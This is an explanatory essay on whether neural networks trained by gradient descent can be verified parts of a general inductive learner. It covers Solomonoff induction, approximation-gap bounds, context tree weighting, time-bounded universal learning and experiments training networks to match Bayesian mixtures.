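# Can neural networks trained by gradient descent be verified parts of a general inductive learner?

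## What it would mean to verify a network inside a learner

An inductive learner uses a finite record of data to predict data it has not seen. A spam filter is an inductive learner built for one kind of data. A general inductive learner has to predict data from sources that nobody fixed in advance, such as weather readings, English text or the output of an unfamiliar program. The strongest practical general predictors are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure called gradient descent sets those numbers from data. Engineers can measure how well a trained network predicts, but they can prove very little about it. The question is whether such a network can be part of a general learner that has been proved to have a useful property.

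The word "induction" has two senses here. Inductive learning generalizes from seen cases to unseen ones, and it can fail. For example, after 010101 a learner may expect a 0, but the source may produce a 1. Mathematical induction is a method of deductive proof. One proves a statement for n = 1, then proves that if it holds for n it also holds for n + 1, which guarantees it for every n. A mathematician can use this method to prove that the probabilities a learner gives to all sequences of n bits add up to 1 for every n, but that proof doesn't make any of the learner's predictions certain.

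### The parts of the learner

Take a learner that predicts the next bit of a binary sequence from the last three bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Its network is about as small as a network can be:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Here p is the probability that the next bit is a 1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The three w's and b are the weights, written together as θ. Large networks feed the outputs of many thousands of such units into one another and can have billions of weights, but they are still functions, because the input determines the output once θ is fixed.

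Training needs a score. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened, in bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, 0.1 costs 3.3 bits, and a probability of zero for something that then happens costs infinitely many. Write L(θ) for the average log loss over the record. Gradient descent repeats one step:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight rises, and α is the step size. Suppose all four weights start at zero, so that p is 1/2 on every context, and the record holds a single case, in which a 1 followed 000. The loss is 1 bit. Its slope is zero in the three w's, because their inputs are all 0, and its slope in b is −0.72. With α = 1, the step moves b to 0.72, which raises p after 000 to 0.67 and lowers the loss to 0.57 bits. But b enters every prediction, so p also rises to 0.67 after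 111, 010 and the other contexts, for which the record holds no evidence. Sharing weights across contexts is how a network generalises, but it is also a large part of why the network's behaviour away from the training data is hard to foresee.

Some log loss is unavoidable when the source is random. If each symbol is independently 1 with probability 3/4, a predictor that assigns the right probability still averages 0.81 bits of loss per symbol. A predictor that always assigns 1/2 averages 1 bit. The difference of 0.19 bits is the KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with a distribution Q when the data come from P. It equals Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) and is zero only when P and Q agree.

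The environment is the process that generates the data, whether random or not. A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that averages the predictions of many candidate environments, weighted by prior and by fit to the data so far. Suppose there are two candidates, a fair coin and a source that only produces 1s, each with a prior weight (its share of belief before any data arrive) of 1/2. The mixture first gives a 1 the probability 3/4. After 111, it multiplies each prior weight by the probability that candidate gave to the data (1/8 for the coin, 1 for the other source) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The coin now has weight 1/9, the other source has 8/9, and the probability of another 1 is 17/18. A single 0 would permanently reduce the weight of the all-1s source to zero.

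Solomonoff induction takes this approach to its limit by considering all computable environments and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. *An Introduction to Induction from an AIT View* (Li, 2012) describes it as a combination of algorithmic information theory with the Bayesian framework. Ray Solomonoff proved that the method's total expected error stays bounded in any computable environment, but no computer can run it exactly.

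Theorems about learning from samples often assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), with each example drawn separately from one fixed distribution. Repeated throws of one coin fit this assumption, but the sequence 010101… does not, because each bit depends on the one before. A source that produces 1s three-quarters of the time for a thousand bits and a quarter of the time after that also violates it. After the change, a predictor that had settled on a probability of 3/4 for 1s would lose an average of 1.6 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for guessing at even odds. A general learner will meet sources like these, so a guarantee that needs i.i.d. data covers only some of the sources it has to predict.

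### Specification, proof and trusted base

Verifying something requires a specification, which states the property exactly, and a proof that the property holds. The result also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that has not been proved correct but must be correct for the verified claim to hold.

Suppose the specification is that p always lies strictly between 0 and 1, which would rule out an infinite loss. The proof takes one line, because e^(−z) is positive for every real number z. But computers round numbers, and in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic σ(40) comes out as exactly 1, so the loss is infinite if the next bit is a 0. Anyone who relied on the proof had, probably without noticing, added exact real arithmetic to a trusted base that already included the compiler and the processor.

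Testing proves a claim about a network only when it covers every case the claim applies to. The three-bit network has eight possible inputs, so eight evaluations settle any question about its outputs. A network that takes a hundred bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so a proof must handle whole sets of them at once.

A proof also cannot settle whether the specification is the right one, and choosing one for a learner is harder than it may look. A specification of good prediction has to name the environments in which it is supposed to hold, because every predictor does badly on some sequence. If the next bit is always the one to which the predictor gave the lower probability, its loss is at least 1 bit at every step.

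### Four things one can prove

Verifying a learning system can mean verifying any of at least four objects. The table gives one claim about each, for the bit predictor.

| Object of the proof | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| The learning method | For every finite record, enough gradient steps of a small enough size bring the average log loss as near as one likes to the lowest that any weights can reach. |
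| The code | At every step the program changes the weights by −α∇L(θ), up to a stated rounding error. |
| The trained network | With the weights now fixed, p lies between 0.05 and 0.95 on all eight contexts. |
| One output | The value 0.94 that the network has just given after 111 is within 0.01 of the probability from the two-candidate Bayesian mixture. |

The claim about the method is true of the one-unit network because its loss is a convex function of the weights, with no separate dips where training could get stuck. The proof doesn't involve a program. Proving the claim about the code is ordinary software verification, and would be just as valuable if the method were poor. Keeping the trained network's probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 guarantees that it never loses more than about 4.3 bits on any symbol, whatever the source does. Anyone can check the claim about the single output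 by comparing that output with 17/18.

That last claim compares the output with another calculation, not with the next bit itself. Usually no proof available beforehand can establish what an open-ended source will produce next. Sequences that follow a known rule are an exception. Suppose the nth bit is 1 exactly when n is composite. If a network predicts a 1 at position 91, the factorisation 7 × 13 proves the prediction correct, however the network arrived at it.

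None of the four claims implies another. We can show this by finding, for each claim, a system for which it is true and the other three are false.

Suppose the program that trains the one-unit network has a sign error, so it adds the gradient where it should subtract it. The theorem about the method, gradient descent, still holds. But on a record of only 1s, the faulty program pushes p after 111 towards zero, which is outside the permitted range and far from the mixture.

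The other cases arise if the network has a middle layer of units that output 0 when their weighted input is 0, and every weight starts at zero. The slopes of all the weights except the final b are then zero and stay zero, so training can only find a constant prediction. A constant prediction is far from the best the network could do on an alternating record, so the claim about the method is false for this design. A program may still carry out every step correctly. Given a record in which 99 of every 100 next bits are 1s, it will bring p close to 0.99 for every context, so the claims about the trained network and its output both fail.

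If the program for the same design has a bug that leaves the weights where they started, the network gives 1/2 everywhere. That is well inside the range, but every other claim on the list is false. If the bug instead scrambles the weights so that p happens to be 0.94 after 111 and 0.001 after 000, the one output passes its check, but the other claims are false.

A theorem about the training method can be combined with a proof that the code implements it correctly. If rounding errors are small enough to be harmless, the two together show that a long enough run yields weights with nearly the lowest possible loss on the recorded data. Extending this result to other data requires a further assumption about the environment, such as that the data are i.i.d.

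### The question in 2015

People working on AI safety were already arguing about this in 2015. On 18 March, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did mathematical research on AI safety, opened a forum for technical discussion of its research problems (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). On the discussion site LessWrong, some readers objected that the forum's rules made advances in machine learning off topic (*New forum for MIRI research*).

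A commenter who worked for MIRI defended the rules by suggesting that researchers could first design a safe AI that relies on Solomonoff induction, then ask to what extent practical algorithms such as deep learning predict bits well enough to replace it in the design. The commenter's main opponent thought this was probably a complete waste of time. The opponent argued that real systems contain no Solomonoff inductors or anything resembling them, and that the first very capable ones would likely be a patchwork of special techniques, to which a proof about an unbounded design might not apply. The MIRI commenter replied that programmers separate a component's interface from its implementation, and that a safe design could likewise depend on criteria that a learning algorithm meets, without fixing how it meets them. The commenter granted that some such abstractions leak.

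The comparison is good, but it doesn't specify what "well enough" means, which is the hard part. A network that closely matches the ideal predictor on average may still differ from it on the few inputs where the rest of the design depends most on the prediction.

The better-known exchange began on 30 July, when Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, posted *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015). He warned that researchers were pushing the capabilities of deep networks without a theory of why they worked so well. The commenter jacob_cannell replied that machine learning resembles computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and nobody bothers to prove a new technique better than an old one. He thought safety would have to come from experiments, beginning with populations of weak systems. Soares said that he did not expect exact solutions either, but that the ad hoc rules of 1970s expert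 systems had also seemed unavoidable until Judea Pearl and others worked out probabilistic graphical models. According to jacob_cannell, those models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis.

Another participant in the same thread was more hopeful about proof, and expected "formal verification of learning systems up to epsilon-delta bounds" to be "quite doable". These bounds come from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a theory whose guarantees hold with high probability over the training sample and limit the error on new cases. LessWrong now lists the commenter as anonymous, but it was evidently eli_sennesh, since jacob_cannell quoted a line from the comment under that name and Soares endorsed eli_sennesh's answer to the same point. In the line jacob_cannell quoted, the commenter wanted more than experiments because a safety guarantee obtained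 while a system has few resources has to remain strong when the system gets more.

Only one reply in the thread, by YVLIAZ, called the claim "perhaps a bit optimistic". YVLIAZ pointed out that the PAC model covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its right answer, and does not deal with learning over time. It also makes some simple things unlearnable, such as finite automata, which people seem to learn easily. Some extensions help, such as letting the learner ask about inputs it chooses. jacob_cannell wanted to drop "formal verification" and keep approximate error bounds, which he thought might also be useful for practical training.

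This disagreement was partly about what the proof applies to. A PAC bound is a theorem about a learning method and a source of data. "Formal verification" more naturally suggests a program or a particular trained network, and a PAC bound alone verifies neither. For a general learner, YVLIAZ's most serious objection is the one about time, because the standard PAC model assumes i.i.d. examples, which a sequence predictor cannot count on. The person who replied to YVLIAZ, also anonymous now and presumably eli_sennesh, accepted that bounds for more complicated hypotheses and learning settings were an open research problem, but wanted to see a theorem proving a limit before calling such bounds impossible.

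## The ideal learner and the cost of approximating it

The guarantee of a Bayesian mixture, unlike a PAC bound, holds on every sequence, regardless of how the sequence was produced. The proof takes only a few lines.

### The mixture inequality

Write μ(x) for the probability that an environment μ gives to a finite sequence x, and w(μ) for the prior weight of μ (which has nothing to do with the weights of a network). The mixture, ξ, gives x the probability

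ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)ν(x)

where the sum runs over all candidate environments ν. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)μ(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives a statement about log loss:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w(μ))

The losses on successive symbols add up to the loss on the whole sequence. So the mixture's total loss exceeds μ's by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits, however long the sequence gets.

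In the earlier example, a fair coin and a source of 1s each had weight 1/2, so the mixture can lose at most 1 bit more than either of them. After 111, the mixture has lost 0.83 bits and the source of 1s has lost none. If a 0 follows, the mixture's total rises to 5 bits and the coin's to 4. The limit on extra loss grows slowly as candidates are added. With about a million of them at equal weight, it is 20 bits for the entire sequence.

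*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the inequality as a result about competing predictors: on every sequence, the mixture does almost as well as the best predictor in its pool, even if no predictor in the pool describes the real source. If μ generates the data, averaging over its sequences shows that the total KL divergence from μ to ξ is also at most log₂(1/w(μ)). *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya, Wenliang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average per symbol after n symbols then shrinks at least as fast as log₂(1/w(μ))/n.

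Many theorems in this area use squared error instead. The squared error at each step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between the learner's probability and the true probability. The expected total over all steps is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times the total KL divergence in bits.

### Solomonoff induction and its computable substitutes

Solomonoff induction gives each computable environment μ a weight of about 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on a fixed universal machine (a computer that can run any program). The allowance log₂(1/w(μ)) is then about K(μ), so the total squared error is at most about K(μ) ln 2. If a 1,000-bit program can simulate the environment, the learner's squared errors add up to at most about 693, however many predictions it makes.

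The choice of universal machine can change a Solomonoff inductor's predictions. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that on some universal machines, the shortest program for ten 0s followed by 1s is shorter than the shortest program for all 0s. An inductor based on such a machine may predict a 1 after seeing ten 0s. Different Solomonoff inductors almost surely converge as data accumulate, but they can still disagree about the eleventh bit.

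The bound also applies to a single sequence, but people train networks on large collections of sequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) uses a mixture over Solomonoff priors to extend the bound to such collections. The complexity of whatever generated a dataset then limits the excess error on that dataset.

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published the core of the argument for why no computer can run such an inductor. Take any computable predictor and write a program that runs it and always outputs the bit it thought less likely. This is the worst-case sequence from earlier, which costs the predictor at least 1 bit per step. But here it comes from a program, so it is one of the computable environments, and a Solomonoff inductor would lose only a finite number of bits on it. The sequence need not be exotic. For a predictor that always says 1/2, with ties going to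 0, it is 0000…

A computer can still approximate the inductor by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those whose output so far matches the data. This total rises towards the right value and never passes it. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, and that ratio can rise or fall as the computation continues. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approach the predictions steadily from below. If one could, a program could output 1s until the inductor's probability for another 1 had provably passed one half, insert a 0, and start again. The sequence would be computable, yet the inductor would keep mispredicting the inserted 0s forever. The approximation does converge to the right predictions eventually, but it never shows how close it is.

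Solomonoff's answer was to treat the ideal as a "gold standard" and approximate it, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Sterkenburg argues that this gives up the one property that made the ideal attractive. At some point the approximation has to stop and predict. If a computable rule decides when, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it; otherwise, nobody can run the procedure. He adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limits.

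Neth also points out that two computable approximations can each rule out a computable sequence that the other allows, so they may disagree forever. Therefore, a defender who relies on convergence to make the choice of machine harmless can't also rely on approximation to make the method usable.

These objections seem decisive against the bare claim that a network "approximates Solomonoff induction", but they are weaker against a claim that specifies which mixture the network approximates and how closely.

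### What an approximation gap costs

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, preprint, October 2026) works out what such a distance guarantees. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, and say they checked and revised the proofs themselves. The main arguments are short enough to follow here.

Their setting resembles the training of a network on many tasks at once. A program picks an environment with probability equal to its prior weight, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the predictor, ρ, to lower its log loss. The expected loss of ρ on such sequences is the loss of the mixture ξ plus the KL divergence from ξ to ρ. So ξ is the best possible predictor, and any loss above that minimum is the approximation gap η. (The next section covers experiments on how close trained networks come.)

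Li and Teng first bound the error in a single environment μ with prior weight w:

total squared error ≤ 1.10 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term comes from the mixture itself, and the second comes from approximating the ideal learner. The division by w arises because the training mixture draws sequences from μ only a fraction w of the time. If a small average gap comes almost entirely from those sequences, the gap on them is about 1/w times as large. In the proof, Li and Teng give each sequence a hidden label that records whether it came from μ, then split the KL divergence into one part for the label and one for each of the two groups.

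Suppose w = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and η = 0.01, so that on average the network loses a hundredth of a bit more than the ideal over an entire sequence. The first term is then 20 and the second is about 10,500. The ideal mixture's total squared error in this environment is at most 14, while the bound for the network is above 11,000.

No proof could remove the second term, as Li and Teng show by building a predictor that is almost perfect on average but very bad in one place. Let μ be an environment that always outputs the same sequence z, and let y be a prefix of z to which the mixture ξ gives a small probability q. The predictor copies ξ everywhere except at the N steps that follow y along z, where it predicts 1/2. When ξ generates the data, each of those steps occurs with probability at most q, and predicting 1/2 there adds at most 1 bit to the gap, so the gap is at most qN. In μ,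 those steps always occur, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error.

Setting N to η/q, rounded down, keeps the gap within η. If q is close to 2⁻²⁰ and η is 0.01, the predictor can guess at even odds about 10,500 times in a row, for a total squared error of about 5,200. This works only if the mixture gives the opening y about as little probability as it gives μ itself. For Solomonoff's mixture, Li and Teng use openings made of m 1s, a 0 and then m bits that no program much shorter than m bits can produce. Each opening is followed by 0s forever. There are infinitely many such openings, so however small η is, the error in some environments can reach the order of η·2^K(μ).

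Li and Teng designed this predictor by hand, and the theorem doesn't imply that gradient descent would find one like it. But someone who knows only η can't rule it out.

The bound is much smaller when the error is averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights. The approximation then adds at most (ln 2)η, which is about 0.007 in the example. At each step, ξ predicts the average of the environments' predictions, weighted by current belief. The mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any point is their variance plus the squared distance from that point to their mean. Here the variance is the error ξ already makes, and the rest is the squared distance between ξ and ρ, which adds up over all steps to at most (ln 2)η, with no division by w. The two results are consistent, because an error of 5,200 in an environment of weight 2⁻²⁰ adds only 0.005 to the average. The same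 reasoning works for KL divergence but fails for squared Hellinger distance, another common measure of error.

Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why models can do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but badly on rare tasks. It also matters for the 2015 proposal to design a safe system around Solomonoff induction and later replace it with a practical predictor. The average bound would support that replacement only if the system's environment were a typical draw from the training mixture. A design that has to work in one particular environment needs the bound with η/w.

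A third theorem covers the cases in between. Suppose the environments met in use follow a different prior, which gives none of them more than C times its training weight. The average excess over the mixture suited to the new prior is then at most

(ln 2)(√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

With C = 1 this is the average result, and with C = 1/w it has the same order as the bound for one environment. If a family of tasks makes up a thousandth of the training mixture and η stays at 0.01, the excess on that family can be as high as 28. Raising the family's share to a tenth lowers the limit to 3.2, with little harm to the other tasks, because the corresponding limit for the original mixture is 0.17. This assumes that training reaches the same gap on the new mixture. Li and Teng see the result as a reason to oversample rare but important tasks and to keep replaying old data during fine-tuning.

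The theorem is much weaker when one universal machine is replaced by another. C can then be as large as 4^c, where c is the length in bits of the translation between the two machines. With a translation of only 100 bits, 4^c is about 10⁶⁰.

In the appendices, Li and Teng propose two ways to protect performance in rare environments. The first sorts the training tasks into categories and minimises the largest gap across categories. If the gap on a category is η′, the average excess within it is at most (ln 2)η′, however rare the category is. This method requires category labels only during training. The predictor can still do badly in a rare environment inside a large category.

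Their second proposal changes the training score to the average of the log loss raised to a power p of at least 2, which gives more weight to rare large losses. The η/w term becomes (η/w)^(1/p), so with p = 2, a value of 10,500 falls to about 100. But η now measures excess squared loss, which is harder to keep small. On a sequence with a log loss of 1,000 bits, an extra hundredth of a bit raises the squared loss by 20. The new bound also contains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so it no longer limits the total error to a fixed amount. Li and Teng have not tested either proposal on a network.

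The larger difficulty is knowing η. Engineers can measure a network's loss, but to find the gap they must subtract the mixture's loss. They can sometimes compute the mixture's loss when the mixture is synthetic, but nobody knows it for text from the internet.

The theorem applies more narrowly to Solomonoff's mixture, because a trained network's gap to it must grow without limit as sequences get longer. This follows from combining the bound for one environment with Putnam's argument. If the gap stayed finite, the network's total squared error would be finite in every computable environment. But every computable predictor, including a trained network, makes a squared error of at least 1/2 at each step of a computable sequence constructed against it. The theorem can therefore cover a network only up to a fixed length, or relative to a more limited mixture.

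Li and Teng do consider predictors trained on a finite number of sequences. The architecture and optimiser make some gap unavoidable, and the chance of exceeding it by more than a chosen margin falls exponentially with the number of training sequences. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every 20-bit sequence is possible, the proof gives no useful bound until there are about 8 trillion training sequences, although only about a million different ones exist.

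### Context tree weighting

One way to avoid the problem is to choose a class of environments small enough to average over exactly. Context tree weighting (CTW), which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, does this for sources whose next bit depends on the last few bits. The number of bits that matter can vary. For instance, the next bit might be a 1 with probability 0.9 after any 1, while after a 0 the probability depends on one more bit. A tree can represent such a source, with a leaf for each context that has its own probability. The tree for this example has three leaves, for the contexts 1, 00 and 10.

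With contexts of up to six bits there are about 210 billion such trees. CTW averages over all of them, and over all possible probabilities at their leaves, while storing only one tree of depth six. Each node of that tree counts how many 0s and how many 1s have followed its context. After a 0s and b 1s, the node's own estimate that the next bit is a 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). Multiplying its successive estimates gives P, the probability the node assigns to all the bits it has seen. The node then combines this with the results from the two longer contexts below it:

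W = ½P + ½(W₀ × W₁)

The first half covers the case where looking further back makes no difference, and the second covers the case where it does. Nodes at the maximum depth use W = P. W at the top is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. A new bit changes only seven nodes, one for each context length from zero to six.

The mixture inequality gives most of the regret bound, which limits the extra loss compared with the best tree in hindsight. A tree with k leaves has k − 1 branching points. Each branching point, and each leaf above the maximum depth, multiplies the prior weight by ½, so the weight is at least 2^−(2k−1). Not knowing the probability at a leaf costs at most another ½ log₂ m + 1 bits if the source visits that leaf m times. Over a sequence of n bits, with n at least k, the total is at most

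(2k − 1) + (k/2) log₂(n/k) + k

For the three-leaf source and a million bits, this comes to about 36 bits. Given six earlier bits as starting context, the bound holds for every sequence, whatever its source. CTW computes its mixture exactly, so it has no approximation gap apart from rounding.

CTW lacks generality. A program of a few lines can perfectly predict a sequence with a 1 at every hundredth place and 0s elsewhere. CTW with six-bit contexts can't see far enough back to tell when the next 1 is due, so it loses about 8 bits in every hundred symbols for as long as the sequence runs. A later section describes how to mix CTW with a network that may find such patterns.

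### Universal learning with a time limit

In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025), a revision of *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025), Hirahara and Nanashima keep the broad class of environments and limit computing time instead. Their class contains any source that a program of s bits can simulate within t steps, and the data need not be i.i.d. The time limit also blocks Putnam's argument. Their learner takes longer than t steps, so a program that runs the learner in order to contradict it is too slow to belong to the class.

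The theorem's condition is that some efficient randomised algorithm can approximate the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of every string. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within t steps. The estimate must lie between the string's complexity without a time limit and its time-bounded complexity, give or take a term that grows only logarithmically with the string's length. Unlike the version without a time limit, time-bounded complexity is computable, because one can run every short program for t steps, but the number of programs to try doubles with each extra bit of length.

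Granted the condition, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a learner that runs in time polynomial in t. It splits the past into two parts, treats one as advice and the other as context, and continues the context in the way that short, fast programs would, given the advice. On all but a fraction δ of occasions, its distribution for the next symbol is within ε of the true one. (The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.)

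The data needed grows in proportion to s and also with ε⁻⁶δ⁻⁵, which is 10¹¹ when ε and δ are both 0.1. A second version needs only on the order of sε⁻²δ⁻¹ symbols, which reduces the factor to 1,000 for the same values. But it requires the sequence length in advance, and its running time is t raised to a power that grows with 1/δ.

If the condition holds, much of cryptography fails. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Suppose it turns 128 bits into a million. A program containing the seed and the generator's code prints that output quickly, so its time-bounded complexity is perhaps a few thousand bits. Nearly all truly random strings of that length have a complexity close to a million. An efficient approximation of this complexity would distinguish the generator's output from random strings and so break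 the generator.

Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. So the condition implies that one-way functions don't exist, as *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) explains for exact computation of the time-bounded measure. Digital signatures need one-way functions, and so does any encryption whose key is much shorter than the message.

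Secure cryptography also implies limits on learning. If secure generators exist, some short, fast programs produce output that no efficient learner can predict much better than by guessing. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), one can efficiently compute the probabilities of a time-bounded universal mixture roughly if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most researchers expect that they do, and the security of everyday communication relies on them. If these researchers are right, the theorem's condition is false, and the theorem is mainly useful for identifying the obstacle to an efficient universal learner. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) adds that narrower learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. CTW is an efficient algorithm for one such task.

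Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without relying on any unproven condition, that they can construct a series of polynomial-time predictors with increasing time limits such that if any efficient algorithm can predict the next bits of a source to a given constant accuracy, one of the predictors can too. Such an algorithm exists exactly when fast programs can compress the source's output block by block, each block given the ones before it, to nearly its theoretical minimum. The user still has to choose a high enough time limit, and Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the predictor may be too slow for practical use.

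## Training networks to predict like a Bayesian learner

Engineers can also train a network to match a Bayesian mixture's predictions. Training is slow, but it does most of the computation in advance, so each later prediction takes a single pass through the network. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the computation done once in training is reused for every later prediction. The method can even approximate mixtures that nobody knows how to compute efficiently. But the training procedure doesn't prove that a particular network's predictions are close to the mixture's, so researchers have tested the method on mixtures they can compute exactly.

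### The training loop and its minimum

As in Li and Teng's setting, each training step draws a source at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to lower its log loss on that sequence. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) call this procedure memory-based meta-learning and each source a task, such as a coin with a particular bias.

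Nobody tells the network which task a sequence came from. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a source of 1s, as in the earlier two-candidate mixture, and look only at those that begin with 111. Eight ninths of them come from the source of 1s, so 17 out of 18 continue with another 1. If the network gives a 1 the probability p in this context, its average loss there is

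−(17/18) log₂ p − (1/18) log₂(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 17/18, the mixture's own prediction. The same reasoning works for every context. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is therefore the Bayesian mixture in which each task's prior weight is its share of the training sequences. The general proof is the one behind Li and Teng's definition of the approximation gap. This minimum is unique as a set of predictions, though many settings of the weights may produce it.

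The weights don't change once training ends, so the network has to infer the task from the sequence as it reads. People who study language models call this in-context learning.

A network matches the mixture only if some setting of its weights produces the mixture's predictions and training finds that setting. The one-unit network from the first section has no such setting, because its input is only the last three bits. If a sequence begins with 111, the mixture gives probability 17/18 that the next bit is 1. If it begins with 0111, the probability is 1/2, because a source of 1s can't have produced the 0. The network must make the same prediction in both cases. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory can't in general learn such mixtures, however flexible it is otherwise. The argument extends to predictors that use only a fixed number of the most recent symbols.

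The data must also lie within the support of the training distribution, meaning that the training tasks could have produced them. The training loss doesn't depend on what the network predicts in a context that never occurs in training, so minimising the loss doesn't determine that prediction. If every training sequence has 256 symbols, this applies to every prediction after the 256th symbol.

The support also limits how far a prompt can steer such a predictor. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review by several of the researchers behind this work, describes a 2025 analysis of this limit. An exact Bayesian predictor treats a prompt as more data, so a prompt of 70 heads and 30 tails prepares it for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Some prompt works for any single task with positive prior weight, but none works for a task outside the support. Usually none works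 for a blend of two tasks either, because further data tend to concentrate belief on one of them.

### Tests against exact algorithms

In the simplest test, in 2020, Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on flips of coins with different biases. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed number of values forward as its memory. According to the review, the networks' predictions on new sequences perfectly matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor. Mikulik and colleagues also matched the networks' internal states to the counts of heads and tails that the exact predictor keeps.

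Genewein and colleagues made the problem harder by letting the coin's bias change at unannounced times. In one of their training distributions, the bias changes at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2, and the same rule then applies recursively to each half. The partition tree weighting (PTW) algorithm computes the exact mixture for this distribution. A slower algorithm, LIN, uses a different prior and averages over every possible placement of the changes.

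They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and Transformers on sequences of 256 bits. (A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has direct access to all the earlier symbols instead of summarising them as it goes.) Each design was trained from ten random starting points and tested on 10,000 new sequences. On PTW data, the best run of every design came close to PTW, with the plain recurrent network slightly behind, but some runs did worse. On LIN data, every run of every design matched LIN almost exactly.

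Their measure was cumulative regret, the extra log loss over a sequence compared with a predictor that knows the coin's true bias at every step. PTW has some regret too, because it must learn the bias. When the test sequences come from the training distribution, subtracting PTW's regret from a network's gives an estimate of the approximation gap η. The review puts this difference on the order of a hundredth of a bit per sequence.

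Under Li and Teng's bound for a single environment, such a small gap guarantees less when the environment has a lower prior weight. A particular pattern of three changes typically has a prior weight of 2⁻⁷, so with η = 0.01 the network's total squared distance from an exact predictor that knows when the changes happen is at most about 9. For a particular pattern of ten changes, the weight is about 2⁻²¹ and the bound rises above 23,000, which is uninformative because no predictor's squared error on 256 bits can exceed 512. Testing wouldn't reveal a problem with that pattern either, since 10,000 random sequences are unlikely to include it even once.

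The networks also picked up the exact algorithms' assumptions. When the segment lengths came from another distribution, networks trained on LIN data did about as well as LIN itself. Those trained on PTW data predicted slightly better than PTW, but this advantage was smaller for the networks that had matched PTW most closely. Genewein and colleagues then trained networks on the new distribution, for which they knew of no exact algorithm, and these networks outperformed LIN. Amortised prediction is most useful when no exact algorithm is known, but nobody can measure η in those cases.

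In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for the sources that CTW handles, with contexts of up to 24 bits. They trained each network on 64 million sequences of 256 bits and tested it on 6,000 new ones. Larger networks did better. The largest Transformer, which had only six layers, matched CTW's regret, and the largest LSTM came close. Plain recurrent networks and those with an added memory tape did worst.

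Easy sources dominate this average. Half the trees drawn from CTW's prior have no branches, so their bits are independent flips of a single coin. In about 70% of all trees drawn, the next bit depends on at most the previous two. In a breakdown by tree depth, the smaller networks predicted well only on very shallow trees. Contexts of 11 bits or more came up too rarely to give reliable figures.

### Random programs as training data

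To get closer to Solomonoff induction, Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training sequences by running random programs. Their language, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, which move a pointer left or right along a tape of numbers, raise or lower the number under it, open or close a loop, and output the number. The computer writes each program while running it, adding a random instruction whenever execution reaches the end of the program so far. This avoids generating code that the program would skip. A run stops after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols.

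If the seven instructions are equally likely, a program of ℓ instructions appears with probability 7^−ℓ. Outputs with short programs are therefore the most common, as under Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the distribution of outputs approaches that prior as the limits on program length, running time and output length rise. A network that fully minimised its log loss on such data would approach it too, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions this requires about capacity and training unrealistic. With fixed limits, the target is only a computable mixture, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

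Choosing instructions with equal probability wastes most of the effort, because only about one program in 5,000 produced anything other than a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore proved that sampling can favour some programs without losing universality, provided the sampling rule is computable and gives every finite program a positive probability. The probability of a program's opening must also shrink to zero as the opening gets longer, so that the sampling never stops being random.

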